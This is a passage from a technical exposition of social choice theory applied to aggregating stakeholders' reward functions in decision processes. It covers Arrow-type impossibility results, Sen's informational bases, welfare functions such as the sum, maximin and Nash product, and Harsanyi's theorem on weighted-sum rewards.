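A different stakeholder might dictate another triple. We can rule this out with a method from *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous* (Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite, 1979). If two free triples share a pair of policies, they must have the same dictator. Otherwise, the two dictators could disagree about the shared pair, and the group couldn't follow both.

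Let $x, y$ and $u, v$ be any two pairs of policies, with $y$ and $u$ different. If the polytope has at least two dimensions, it contains a policy $w$ that is not on the line through $x$ and $y$, the line through $y$ and $u$, or the line through $u$ and $v$, because three lines can't cover an area. The triples $\{x,y,w\}$, $\{y,w,u\}$ and $\{w,u,v\}$ are then free, and each shares a pair with the next, so whoever dictates $x$ against $y$ also dictates $u$ against $v$. If $y$ and $u$ are the same policy, the first and last triples are enough. Since this holds for any two pairs, one stakeholder dictates the whole ranking.

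The general theorem has two conditions on the possible preferences. They must be saturating, meaning that stakeholders can rank at least two pairs of alternatives in more than one way, and that a chain of free triples connects any two such pairs. All stakeholders must also have the same set of possible rankings. Both conditions hold here if each stakeholder's reward function can be anything, independently of the others. The theorem doesn't require the group's ranking to come from a reward function, so allowing a more complicated collective ranking doesn't avoid the impossibility.

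Le Breton and Weymark show why the second condition matters with an example of two stakeholders and four alternatives. The first stakeholder always ranks $w$ at the top and the second always ranks it at the bottom, but both can rank the other three in any order. A rule can follow the first stakeholder on those three and always put $w$ last, so that neither stakeholder is a dictator. This is hardly a fair compromise, since the first stakeholder still decides every comparison that was not fixed in advance. They show that one stakeholder decides all such comparisons whenever the preferences are saturating but the stakeholders' sets of possible rankings differ.

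Economists had asked the same question about lotteries. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when people rank lotteries by expected utility. Kalai and Schmeidler proved this ten years later for four or more alternatives, using a continuity assumption, and Hylland then showed that the assumption was unnecessary. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2005) extends related results to rules that use utility numbers.

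Banning randomised policies doesn't avoid the theorem either. Deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, and no corner lies between two others. Any three deterministic policies with different occupancy measures therefore form a free triple.

### Three actions and two actions

With one state and three actions, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. The scheduler fits this case if its actions are the three queue orders $x$, $y$ and $z$. The corners form a free triple, and the impossibility holds.

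Brandl and Brandt show that if neither the stakeholders' preferences over lotteries nor the group's have to be transitive, one rule that treats all stakeholders alike meets both Pareto and IIA. It would resolve the scheduler's majority cycle by choosing each queue order with probability 1/3. However, the result assumes that a stakeholder prefers one lottery to another exactly when it is more likely to produce the better alternative. Stakeholders who rank policies by return don't generally have such preferences. For example, a laboratory with returns of 2, 1.9 and 0 from $x$, $y$ and $z$ would have to be indifferent between $y$ and a coin toss between $x$ and $z$, even though the coin toss has an expected return of only 1.

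With one state and two actions, a policy is a single probability $p$ of taking the first action, and the polytope is a line segment. Each stakeholder wants $p$ as high as possible, wants it as low as possible, or doesn't care. Under majority rule, the group ranks higher values of $p$ above lower ones if more stakeholders want it high, does the reverse if more want it low, and otherwise ranks all policies equally. This ranking is always complete and transitive. The rule also satisfies Pareto and IIA, and it has no dictator when there are two or more stakeholders. There are infinitely many policies, so the number of alternatives isn't what causes the impossibility.

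A larger decision process rarely avoids the impossibility this way. Each reachable state adds one dimension to the polytope for every action it offers beyond the first. So the polytope is a line segment only if exactly one reachable state offers a choice, and that choice is between two actions. Two yes-or-no choices in different states are enough for the impossibility to hold, provided that rewards can depend freely on states and actions.

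### When one scale is enough

Majority rule also works on a single scale if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each stakeholder has a favourite point on the scale and likes alternatives less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose an operator only has to set a robot's top speed, and three stakeholders prefer 2, 3 and 6 km/h. The median, 3, beats any higher speed because the stakeholders who prefer 2 and 3 vote for it, and it beats any lower speed because those who prefer 3 and 6 do. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority rule gives a complete ranking with the median favourite on top.

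If preferences are single-peaked and nobody is indifferent, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Suppose majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Any two majorities have a member in common, so somebody prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, and therefore ranks $z$ last. In the same way, somebody ranks $x$ last and somebody ranks $y$ last. This is impossible, because with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle alternative last.

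With an even number of stakeholders, ties can make the group's ranking inconsistent. If one stakeholder ranks the speeds 3, 6, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 6, the votes tie between 6 and 2 and between 2 and 3, yet both prefer 3 to 6. The operator can fix this by adding "phantom voters", which are fixed artificial rankings that are also single-peaked. With $n$ real stakeholders and $n-1$ phantoms, the total is odd, and the real stakeholders outvote the phantoms whenever the real stakeholders all agree, so Pareto holds. The operator can also use phantoms to build in caution. With three stakeholders and two phantoms that always favour the lowest speed, the group chooses the lowest of the three stakeholders' favourites.

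This works only if preferences are single-peaked, and putting a policy's settings on a scale doesn't guarantee that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

A second dimension usually brings the cycles back. For example, suppose the favourites of stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 3, and each stakeholder prefers whatever is closer. Alternative $x$ is on the side from 1 to 3, at distance 1 from corner 1; $y$ is on the side from 2 to 1, at distance 1 from corner 2; and $z$ is on the side from 3 to 2, at distance 1 from corner 3. Stakeholder 1 is at distance 1 from $x$, distance 2 from $y$ and distance about 2.65 from $z$. The others have the same distances in rotated order, so the three rankings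 are again $x, y, z$; $y, z, x$; and $z, x, y$. Each stakeholder has a single favourite point, but there is no longer a middle alternative that nobody ranks last. Border proved in 1984 that Arrow's conditions conflict for preferences of this kind in two or more dimensions.

### Rewards that depend on a few features

Rewards are often weighted sums of a few features, such as speed and accuracy. The stakeholders then care only about a policy's total for each feature, however many dimensions the polytope has.

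If there are two features and every stakeholder wants more of both, majority rule works again. Suppose four policies have these totals, and stakeholder $i$ gives speed the weight $w_i$ and accuracy the weight $1-w_i$:

| Policy | Speed | Accuracy | Value at $w=0.9$ | Value at $w=0.6$ | Value at $w=0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| $b$ | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
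| $c$ | 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| $d$ | 0 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The majority ranking is $b, c, a, d$, the same as that of the stakeholder with the median weight. They match because the median stakeholder is always on the winning side of a strict majority. If one policy is better on both features, everyone prefers it. If one is faster and the other more accurate, everyone whose weight on speed is above some threshold prefers the faster one. The median stakeholder isn't a dictator, because somebody else may have the median weight in another profile. But if some stakeholders could want less speed or less accuracy, the weights could point in any direction and free triples would return.

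With three features, agreement that more is better no longer avoids the impossibility. Kalai and colleagues proved the impossibility for three or more public goods when people's preferences are convex, continuous and strictly increasing in every good. Le Breton and Weymark report that it holds even if the preferences are linear. These results don't automatically carry over to policies, because they assume that every non-negative combination of goods is available, while a decision process offers only a bounded set of feature totals.

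A small example shows that the problem remains. Let policies $x$, $y$ and $z$ have feature totals of (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Each of three stakeholders gives a weight of 0.8 to a different feature and 0.1 to the other two. The first values $x$ at 1.7, $y$ at 1.0 and $z$ at 0.3, and the other two stakeholders' rankings complete a Condorcet cycle. Equal weights make the three policies tie, and small changes to those weights can produce any ranking. The policies therefore form a free triple, so other rules fail too.

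### Many linked issues and a sample of people

All these restrictions concern what stakeholders can prefer. An AI system may also be limited in which collective rankings it can carry out, and its developers usually see only a sample of people's preferences. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models both limits. Each person ranks the possible outcomes of many issues, and every issue has the same number of outcomes. The mechanism receives a finite sample in which each entry is one person's ranking on one issue. It then chooses from a limited set of candidates, each of which contains one ranking for every issue. For a language model, the candidates are those that some version of the model could carry out.

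If every issue is a yes-or-no question, majority voting works well. The mechanism picks the candidate that agrees with the most sampled answers. With enough samples, this candidate very likely agrees with the whole population almost as much as the best candidate does. A more flexible set of candidates requires more samples, because it can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

With three or more outcomes per issue, Qiu replaces Arrow's conditions with versions that hold with a probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. If two candidates differ only in the order of two outcomes on one issue, and everyone prefers the same order, the mechanism must not choose the candidate with the other. Its ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how the population divides over those two. Unless the population divides exactly in half, the mechanism must settle on one order. Qiu doesn't need to ban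 dictators because the mechanism doesn't receive information about who gave which answer, so no group smaller than half the population can always get its way.

Qiu first proves that no mechanism meets these conditions when every package of rankings is available. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs that each act as a single voter, which turns the problem into Arrow's.

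The second theorem allows links between issues. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes, say $c$ above $c'$, privileged if every candidate with the opposite order has a counterpart that puts $c$ above $c'$ and is otherwise identical. Each privileged order gives an arrow from $c$ to $c'$. If the arrows for at least one issue form a loop through three or more outcomes, no mechanism meets the conditions. Such a loop lets the mechanism rearrange those outcomes freely without changing anything else. It plays a similar role to a free triple, but it concerns the available results rather than the stakeholders' preferences.

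The proof follows Arrow's. If two thirds of the population prevail over the other third, we can split the larger group into parts with 2/9 and 4/9 of the population and use a Condorcet cycle to show that one of the parts is decisive. This is a contradiction because both parts are smaller than half the population. If the one third prevails instead, the contradiction is immediate.

Qiu illustrates the condition with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for three defendants, the first accused of a \$5,000 burglary, the second of a \$50,000 burglary and the third of fraud. If the jury won't punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one, the more lenient orders are privileged for the first defendant and the harsher orders for the second, and this constraint alone creates no loop. But the fraud case is unrelated to the burglaries, so every order is available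 there, and that one issue is enough to produce the impossibility.

The converse is weaker. For any pattern of arrows without such a loop, Qiu constructs a set of candidates with at least those arrows, along with a mechanism that meets the conditions. Qiu leaves open whether other candidate sets with the same arrows could still lead to an impossibility. Qiu also suggests that trained models have privileged orders because of their built-in tendencies, such as treating similar cases alike, but supports this with examples and does not measure any model's candidate set.

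## Does it help to know how strongly each stakeholder prefers one policy to another?

The aggregation rules so far have received only rankings. Returns also show how strong each preference is. Amartya Sen found in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that giving a rule this extra information doesn't help avoid a dictator unless the operator can also compare the returns across stakeholders.

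### Numbers in place of rankings

Sen replaced each stakeholder's ranking with a number for each alternative. For policies, these numbers are the returns $J_i(\pi)$. An aggregation rule then turns every possible profile of returns into a complete and transitive collective ranking. Pareto and the ban on dictators stay the same, but IIA becomes weaker. The group now has to rank $x$ and $y$ the same way in two profiles only if each stakeholder's return from $x$ is the same in both, and so is their return from $y$. A rule may therefore use the size of the returns as well as their order.

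Sen used an invariance condition to specify which features of the numbers mean anything. It lists the changes to the returns that must leave the collective ranking alone. The fewer changes it lists, the more information the rule can use. In this table, $a$ and every $a_i$ are positive:

| What the operator can meaningfully compare | Changes that must not affect the collective ranking |
| --- | --- |
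| Only the order of each stakeholder's returns | Any increasing function of $J_i$, a different one for each stakeholder |
| Each stakeholder's own gains and losses | $a_i J_i + b_i$ |
| Gains and losses across stakeholders | $a J_i + b_i$ |
| Levels across stakeholders | Any increasing function, the same one for everybody |
| Both gains and levels across stakeholders | $a J_i + b$ |

The top row is Arrow's problem.

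### Strength without comparison

Sen's theorem covers the case where the operator knows how strongly each stakeholder prefers one alternative to another but cannot compare stakeholders with one another. With three or more alternatives, any rule that meets the remaining conditions still makes one stakeholder a dictator.

To see why, take two profiles in which every laboratory orders $x$ and $y$ the same way, though perhaps not with the same strength. Suppose laboratory 1's returns from $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 2, 1.9 and 0 in the first profile, and 2, 1 and 0 in the second. Multiplying its first-profile returns by 10 and subtracting 18 gives 2, 1 and −18, which match the second profile for $x$ and $y$. We can do the same for every other laboratory with its own multiplier and constant. The multiplier is the difference between its returns from $x$ and $y$ in the second profile divided by the difference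 in the first, which is positive because the laboratory orders $x$ and $y$ the same way in both. (A laboratory that is indifferent in both needs only a new constant.) By the invariance condition, these changes don't affect the collective ranking. Every laboratory's returns from $x$ and $y$ are now the same in both profiles, so by IIA the group must rank $x$ and $y$ the same way in both.

The collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ therefore depends only on how each stakeholder orders them. This is Arrow's original version of IIA, so his theorem implies that one stakeholder is a dictator. The argument also works for policies, since a rescaled reward function is still a reward function and the impossibility result for ranking policies by return holds in almost every decision process.

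*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains the problem using the third alternative. A return of 1.9 from $y$ shows that laboratory 1 likes $y$ nearly as much as $x$ only when both are compared with $z$, and under IIA the group cannot use information about $z$ when it ranks $x$ and $y$.

Sen's rules have to produce only a ranking, whereas the rules in Samuelson's conjecture must turn the members' utility functions over lotteries into one for the group. In *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) showed that the conjecture is false without the continuity condition they used to prove it, which is roughly that small changes in the members' preferences never cause a sudden change in the group's. Hylland's later theorem does not use that condition, so it must rest on somewhat different assumptions.

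### One welfare function

Once the operator can compare stakeholders, Arrow's conditions no longer force a dictator, but they still narrow the choice a great deal.

Suppose that in one profile $x$ gives two stakeholders returns of 3 and 1, and $y$ gives them 2 and 2. In a second profile, two different policies, $z$ and $w$, give those same pairs of returns. Suppose also that the rule satisfies Pareto indifference, which means that the group is indifferent whenever every stakeholder is. In a third profile, $x$ and $z$ both give 3 and 1, while $y$ and $w$ both give 2 and 2. The group is then indifferent between $x$ and $z$, and between $y$ and $w$, so by transitivity it ranks $x$ against $y$ as it ranks $z$ against $w$. By IIA, the group must therefore rank $x$ against $y$ in the first profile as it ranks $z$ against $w$ in the second.

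So it makes no difference which policy produced a list of returns. If the rule is also continuous, a single formula gives the whole ranking:

$$x \succsim y \iff W(J_1(x), \dots, J_n(x)) \ge W(J_1(y), \dots, J_n(y))$$

$W$ is a welfare function. Hall and colleagues state the theorem for three or more alternatives, with Pareto, IIA and continuity as the conditions. Their version of continuity implies Pareto indifference, so they don't need to assume it separately. If everyone is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and we make $x$ slightly better for everyone, then $x$ ranks above $y$ by Pareto. As the improvement shrinks to zero, continuity implies that $x$ is still at least as good as $y$ in the limit. The same argument with $x$ and $y$ swapped shows that $y$ is at least as good as $x$, so the two rank equally.

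Roberts published a version of the theorem in 1980 with a weaker continuity condition, but Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, found a two-person counterexample in which welfare drops abruptly at the point where both people have a utility of 0. A somewhat stronger condition repairs the proof.

A rule based on a welfare function can't take account of who owns the machine or who was promised time on it, unless those facts affect somebody's return. But it can take account of the fact that Peter is rich and Paul is poor. Their rankings of the transfer don't show which of them is poor, but their returns can if the operator can compare levels.

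### Comparing gains

Suppose the operator can compare gains but not levels. It then makes sense to claim that laboratory 1 gains twice as much from a change as laboratory 2 loses, but not that laboratory 1 is better off. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that the only rules left are weighted sums. As Roberts sets out the theorem, the conditions are unrestricted domain, IIA, Pareto and no dictator, along with invariance to the changes $aJ_i + b_i$. If the rule must also treat all stakeholders alike, a condition known as anonymity, the weights are equal and the group ranks policies by their total return. When two totals are equal, these conditions allow other facts about the alternatives to break the tie. (John Harsanyi reached weighted sums by a different route, through expected utility, which the next section covers.)

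A short argument shows why the rule adds the stakeholders' returns, in the case of two stakeholders and a continuous, anonymous rule. Let policy $x$ give returns of (4, 1) and policy $y$ give (2, 3), so both total 5.

1. By anonymity, (4, 1) is as good as (1, 4).
2. Subtract 1 from all of the first stakeholder's returns and 3 from all of the second's, which must not affect the ranking. The two lists become (0, 1) and (1, 0).
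3. These tie by anonymity, so $x$ and $y$ tie as well.

If $x$ gave (4, 2) instead, it would tie with (2.5, 3.5) by the same reasoning. Everyone prefers (2.5, 3.5) to $y$'s (2, 3), so $x$ would rank above $y$.

Knowing only the order of the stakeholders' gains and losses isn't enough. Suppose stakeholder 1 gains more from having $x$ instead of $y$ than stakeholder 2 loses, and stakeholder 2 loses more than stakeholder 3. If the gain is 5 and the losses are 3 and 1, $x$ is better in total. If the gain is 4 and the losses are 3 and 2, $y$ is better, although the order is the same. Roberts proves that if a rule can use only the order of the gains and losses between the two alternatives it is ranking, it must give equal weight to two stakeholders and no weight to anyone else.

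The operator can avoid this problem by considering more policies. Suppose stakeholder 2 prefers some policy $z$ to $y$ by as much as stakeholder 3 prefers $y$ to $x$. Then the combined loss of stakeholders 2 and 3 from replacing $y$ with $x$ equals stakeholder 2's loss from replacing $z$ with $x$, and the operator can compare that single loss with stakeholder 1's gain. So even a simple sum requires "irrelevant" alternatives to construct the scale, though not to apply it.

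### Comparing levels

Suppose the operator can tell which stakeholders are better off but can't compare the sizes of their gains. If the rule satisfies Pareto, IIA, continuity and anonymity, it must rank policies by the return of whoever occupies a fixed position, such as the worst-off, median or best-off stakeholder. Hall and colleagues then add an equity condition: a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off never makes things worse, provided it affects nobody else and doesn't reverse their positions. Only the rule that uses the worst-off position satisfies this condition. That rule, maximin, chooses the policy with the highest minimum return, and economists associate it with the philosopher John Rawls.

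Maximin treats (1, 5) and (1, 2) as equally good, although one stakeholder prefers the first and the other is indifferent. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst returns, then the third-worst, and so on. It uses the same information as maximin but is not continuous. Leximin ranks (1, 5) above (1, 2), but if the 1 in the first list falls to 0.999, the order reverses.

Maximin has a different weakness, which is that a stakeholder who is indifferent between two policies can affect how the group ranks them. Maximin ranks (1, 5) and (1, 2) equally, but if the first stakeholder gets 9 from both policies instead of 1, it ranks (9, 5) above (9, 2). Separability rules this out, and leximin satisfies separability. Roberts credits Deschamps and Gevers (1978) with showing that when the operator can compare both gains and levels, adding separability leaves only rules that focus on the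 worst-off, rules that focus on the best-off, and total utility.

Grades are a practical way to compare levels. An odd number of people, at least three, can rank alternatives by their median grade, and this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The method depends on "good" meaning the same to everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people can have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

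An operator who can compare both gains and levels can use more rules, such as a mixture of the average return and the lowest one. But Roberts shows that these rules are still rigid. Suppose the group finds (8, 14) as good as (10, 10). The first list differs from the second by −2 and +4. Rescaling everyone's returns together can halve or double those differences, so the group must also find (9, 12) and (6, 18) as good as (10, 10). The group therefore can't tolerate small inequalities and become stricter as they grow. Adding the same constant to all returns must not matter either, so the group can't treat a society where everyone is destitute differently from one where everyone is rich. That would require an independent scale for measuring returns.

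### Rewards have no natural unit

A stakeholder's full ranking of randomised policies determines their returns only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point. Behaviour usually reveals less, since many reward functions make the same policy optimal. So an operator who infers rewards from behaviour has at best the kind of information covered by Sen's theorem, and has to add information or give up one of the theorem's conditions.

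In the scheduler example, doubling one laboratory's rewards changed which policy had the highest total. The next example doubles stakeholder 2's rewards and compares the sum with two other welfare functions:

| | Returns from $x$ | Returns from $y$ | Better by sum | Better by minimum | Better by product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | 10, 4 | 7, 6 | $x$ (14 to 13) | $y$ (6 to 4) | $y$ (42 to 40) |
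| Stakeholder 2's rewards doubled | 10, 8 | 7, 12 | $y$ (19 to 18) | $x$ (8 to 7) | $y$ (84 to 80) |

Stakeholder 2's behaviour can't show which row is right. The sum and the minimum both change their verdict, in opposite directions.

An operator may still have a rough idea of how the stakeholders' units compare. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost combined, even without a precise scale. In the table, stakeholder 1 gains 3 from $x$ instead of $y$ and stakeholder 2 loses 2, so $x$ has the higher total as long as one unit of stakeholder 2's return is worth less than 1.5 of stakeholder 1's. If the operator is sure that the true figure lies between 0.8 and 1.25, $x$ ranks higher. If it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the operator can leave the two policies unranked. With no idea of the figure, the operator can rank only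 the pairs on which the stakeholders agree.

Another approach is to measure each stakeholder's welfare in units of a single good. Roberts describes this for income, where a person's situation is scored by the income that would make them equally well off in a fixed benchmark situation. An operator could do the same with hours of machine time. This produces comparable numbers, but it assumes that an hour is worth the same to every laboratory.

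The product doesn't need a common unit, because doubling one stakeholder's returns doubles every policy's product. It does need a meaningful zero. If the operator can identify a benchmark outcome, such as what happens if the system shuts down, each stakeholder's gain over the benchmark is independent of where the zero point lies. Hall and colleagues report that if we relax IIA so that the ranking may also depend on returns from one fixed benchmark, Sen's impossibility gives way to the Nash product, named after John Nash's work on bargaining:

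$$W(x) = \prod_i \left[J_i(x) - J_i(x^\circ)\right]^{c_i}$$

Here $x^\circ$ is the benchmark, which must be worse for everyone than any other feasible outcome. The exponents $c_i$ are never negative, and at least one is positive. Anonymity requires them all to be equal. Without it, unequal exponents can reflect different entitlements or the number of people each stakeholder represents.

The argument for sums also explains why this rule multiplies gains. Multiplying a stakeholder's gains by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms, and a continuous, anonymous rule that is unaffected by adding a different constant for each stakeholder must rank policies by a sum. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so ranking policies by that sum is the same as ranking them by the product of the gains.

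The choice among the three rules for cutting back solar power depends on how well the operator can compare producers' losses. If every producer has an identical rooftop system on the same tariff, the operator can compare losses and minimise the total cut. If producers differ in ways the operator can't check, the Nash product is suitable, and it gives the logarithmic rule when the benchmark is a complete shutdown. An operator who can only tell which producer is worst affected can minimise the largest cut.

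The choice of benchmark can change which policy wins, however. With a benchmark of 0 for both stakeholders, the product of the gains in the table's original rewards is 42 for $y$ and 40 for $x$, so $y$ wins. If stakeholder 1's benchmark is 4 instead, the gains become 6 and 4 from $x$ and 3 and 6 from $y$, and $x$ wins by 24 to 18.

### Rescaling everyone to the range 0 to 1

The usual repair for missing units is to rescale each stakeholder's returns so that the worst policy counts as 0 and the best as 1, and then add them:

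$$W(\pi) = \sum_i \frac{J_i(\pi) - m_i}{M_i - m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is stakeholder $i$'s return from their worst policy and $M_i$ their return from their best. This rule is called relative utilitarianism. Doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it now has no effect. But the rule treats stakeholders alike and satisfies Pareto, so by Sen's theorem it must violate IIA.

Hall and colleagues show this with costs, where lower is better. They divide each agent's cost by its range without first subtracting the minimum, which does not change the ranking.

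| | Costs of $x$ | Costs of $y$ | Costs of $z$ | Ranges | Total for $x$ | Total for $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| After | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 8 | 3, 6 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

Changing only $z$ breaks the tie between $x$ and $y$. The new $z$ widens the second agent's range more than the first's, so the second agent's preference for $y$ over $x$ now counts for less, which favours $x$.

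Adding an action to a decision process can have the same effect. Suppose one laboratory's returns range from 0 to 10, and an engineer adds an action that would destroy its data, for a return of −10. The range doubles, so each unit of that laboratory's return counts half as much, even if no one would ever consider using the action. The operator can reduce the problem by fixing in advance which policies define the range. Hall and colleagues accept such departures from IIA if the designer makes them deliberately and explains them.

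Rescaling also assumes that everyone has equally much at stake. If the choice of policy determines whether one laboratory has to close, but only whether another waits a few extra minutes, both laboratories' preferences are still scaled from 0 to 1. Assuming equal stakes may be reasonable for an operator who knows nothing about them. Roberts defends the Borda count with a similar argument, that someone who wants to maximise total utility but knows only the rankings has no reason to expect one step in a ranking to be worth more than another, so it makes sense to count all steps equally. Both methods estimate how strongly stakeholders prefer one policy to another when this isn't known, and an operator who has better evidence about the stakes should use that instead.

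### Axioms for decision processes

Kulkarni and Neth apply these results to a decision process in which the state records what the group's members currently want, and a single reward function scores each action in each state. The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers implies that if this reward satisfies Pareto, IIA, anonymity and the invariance condition for comparable gains, it ranks the actions in each state by the members' total utility, apart from possible ties. Kulkarni and Neth infer that the reward is an increasing function $f$ of that total, with the same $f$ in every state.

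This doesn't follow, because their conditions compare actions only within a state. A reward equal to the total in one state and ten times the total in another would meet them all. The shape of $f$ also affects which policy is best over several steps. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy produces totals of 4 and 4 over two steps while another produces 0 and 9. Adding the totals favours the second policy, by 9 to 8, but adding their square roots favours the first, by 4 to 3. The conditions determine the best action for a single step, but not how to trade one step against another.

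Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this gap by applying axioms to returns from whole policies. They consider processes with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and require four things of a welfare measure:

- It rises if some stakeholder's return rises and nobody's falls.
- It treats stakeholders alike.
- If one policy scores at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, some mixture of the first and third scores the same as the second. The mixing applies to occupancy measures.
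- Its ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between the two returns for each stakeholder.

If every state offers at least four actions, a measure that meets all the conditions must rank policies by the Nash product. Maximin fails the conditions on rising returns and on ratios. A weighted sum that gives more weight to the worse-off fails the condition on ratios.

That condition is enough to exclude the sum and the minimum, because the ratios between $x$ and $y$ are the same in both rows of the example with doubled rewards. But ratios are meaningful only if the zero is, so the theorem gives someone who doubts that a reward of 0 means the same thing for everybody, or anything at all, no reason to prefer the product. The theorem also requires every return to be positive. If one stakeholder gets 0 from two policies and the other gets 1 from the first and 2 from the second, both products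 are 0, although the condition on rising returns requires the second policy to score higher.

Mandal and Gan also prove that, with $n$ stakeholders, the policy with the highest product gives each of them at least $1/n$ of what they would get from the maximin policy, as long as the maximin policy gives everyone something. For two stakeholders this is a half, and they show that no better general guarantee is possible.

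Since each of these welfare functions has a principled defence, developers can reasonably disagree about which to use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a game in which the sum, the minimum and the product are each highest under a different joint policy. Two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The third joint policy is to toss a coin that both can see and let it decide whether they both choose B or both choose S.

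| Joint policy | Returns | Sum | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose B | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If one developer trains an agent to maximise the sum and another trains an agent to maximise the minimum, the first agent will choose B, the second will choose S, and both will get nothing.

The Nash product also ranks the coin toss between the two joint policies above either one, which no reward function can do. A group that adopts the Nash product can therefore rank policies consistently and still be unable to express that ranking as a reward function.

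## Can the group's preference be written as a single reward function?

Most welfare functions, like the Nash product, rank policies in ways that no single reward function can express. The exception is a weighted sum of the members' returns. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that a group must rank policies by such a sum if its preferences over gambles follow the same rules as its members' preferences.

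### Harsanyi's theorem

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number and ranks gambles by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Stakeholders who rank policies by expected return already do this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any complete and transitive ranking of gambles has this form if it also meets two conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$ and another is worse. Independence means that if $p$ is better than $q$, then a coin toss between $p$ and any $r$ is better than a coin toss between $q$ and $r$.

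The Nash product violates independence. In the game with choices B and S, it ranks the two matching choices equally. Independence then requires a coin toss between them to rank equally with S for certain, but the Nash product ranks the coin toss higher.

Harsanyi assumed that every stakeholder maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that Pareto indifference holds (the group is indifferent whenever every stakeholder is). The group's value for a policy must then be

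$$V(\pi) = c + \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

with the same constant $c$ and weights $w_i$ for every policy.

An example with two stakeholders shows why. Suppose the group values a policy with returns (0, 0) at 0, one with returns (1, 0) at 3, and one with returns (0, 1) at 2. A coin toss between the last two gives each stakeholder 0.5 and is worth 2.5 to the group, the average of 3 and 2. Both stakeholders are indifferent between this coin toss and any other policy that gives them 0.5 each, so by Pareto indifference that policy is also worth 2.5. Similarly, a coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 0) has returns of (1, 0), so (2, 0) must be worth 6. Repeating this reasoning shows that the group values every policy at $3J_1 + 2J_2$.

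*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* quotes the philosopher John Broome's complaint that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". In the example, the structure arises because a gamble's returns to the stakeholders and its value to the group are both averaged over its possible outcomes in the same way. The group's value must therefore be a linear function of the stakeholders' returns.

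The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which needn't be equal or even positive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses Pareto indifference rather than a stronger condition because, if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the group may want to do the opposite of what the sociopath prefers. If we add the ordinary Pareto condition, we can always choose nonnegative weights. The weights also compensate for the arbitrary units of the rewards, since halving a stakeholder's weight cancels the effect of doubling their rewards.

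Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with the earlier result that a rule for combining utility functions over lotteries must have a dictator. The theorem applies to one profile at a time, so the weights can differ between profiles. A dictator is required only when IIA links the profiles. An operator who uses Harsanyi's theorem therefore still needs a way to choose weights for the stakeholders at hand.

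Claiming that the group is adding up welfare requires another assumption. The theorem's numbers represent each stakeholder's preferences over gambles, and those numbers need not measure wellbeing. If a stakeholder's wellbeing were the square root of their return, the group would still have to add returns, so it would not be maximising total wellbeing.

If all stakeholders have the same discount factor and the same beliefs about how the process works, the weighted sum of their returns is the return from a single reward function, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$. A standard learning algorithm can train on this function.

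### Objectives that no reward function matches

Harsanyi's theorem covers all gambles over a finite set of outcomes. A decision process may have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles over them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version for this setting. If an ordinary reward function orders all policies as the group does, then some weighted sum of the stakeholders' rewards also gives that order. (The proof uses Pareto indifference, although their definition of a group objective doesn't mention it.)

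The argument uses occupancy measures and starts from a policy that takes every action with some positive probability, so its occupancy measure can move slightly in any direction within the polytope. If a small move leaves every stakeholder's return unchanged, the group is indifferent to it, so the return from the group's reward function must also stay the same. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function that stays constant whenever the stakeholders' returns $J_1, \dots, J_n$ all stay constant can only be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

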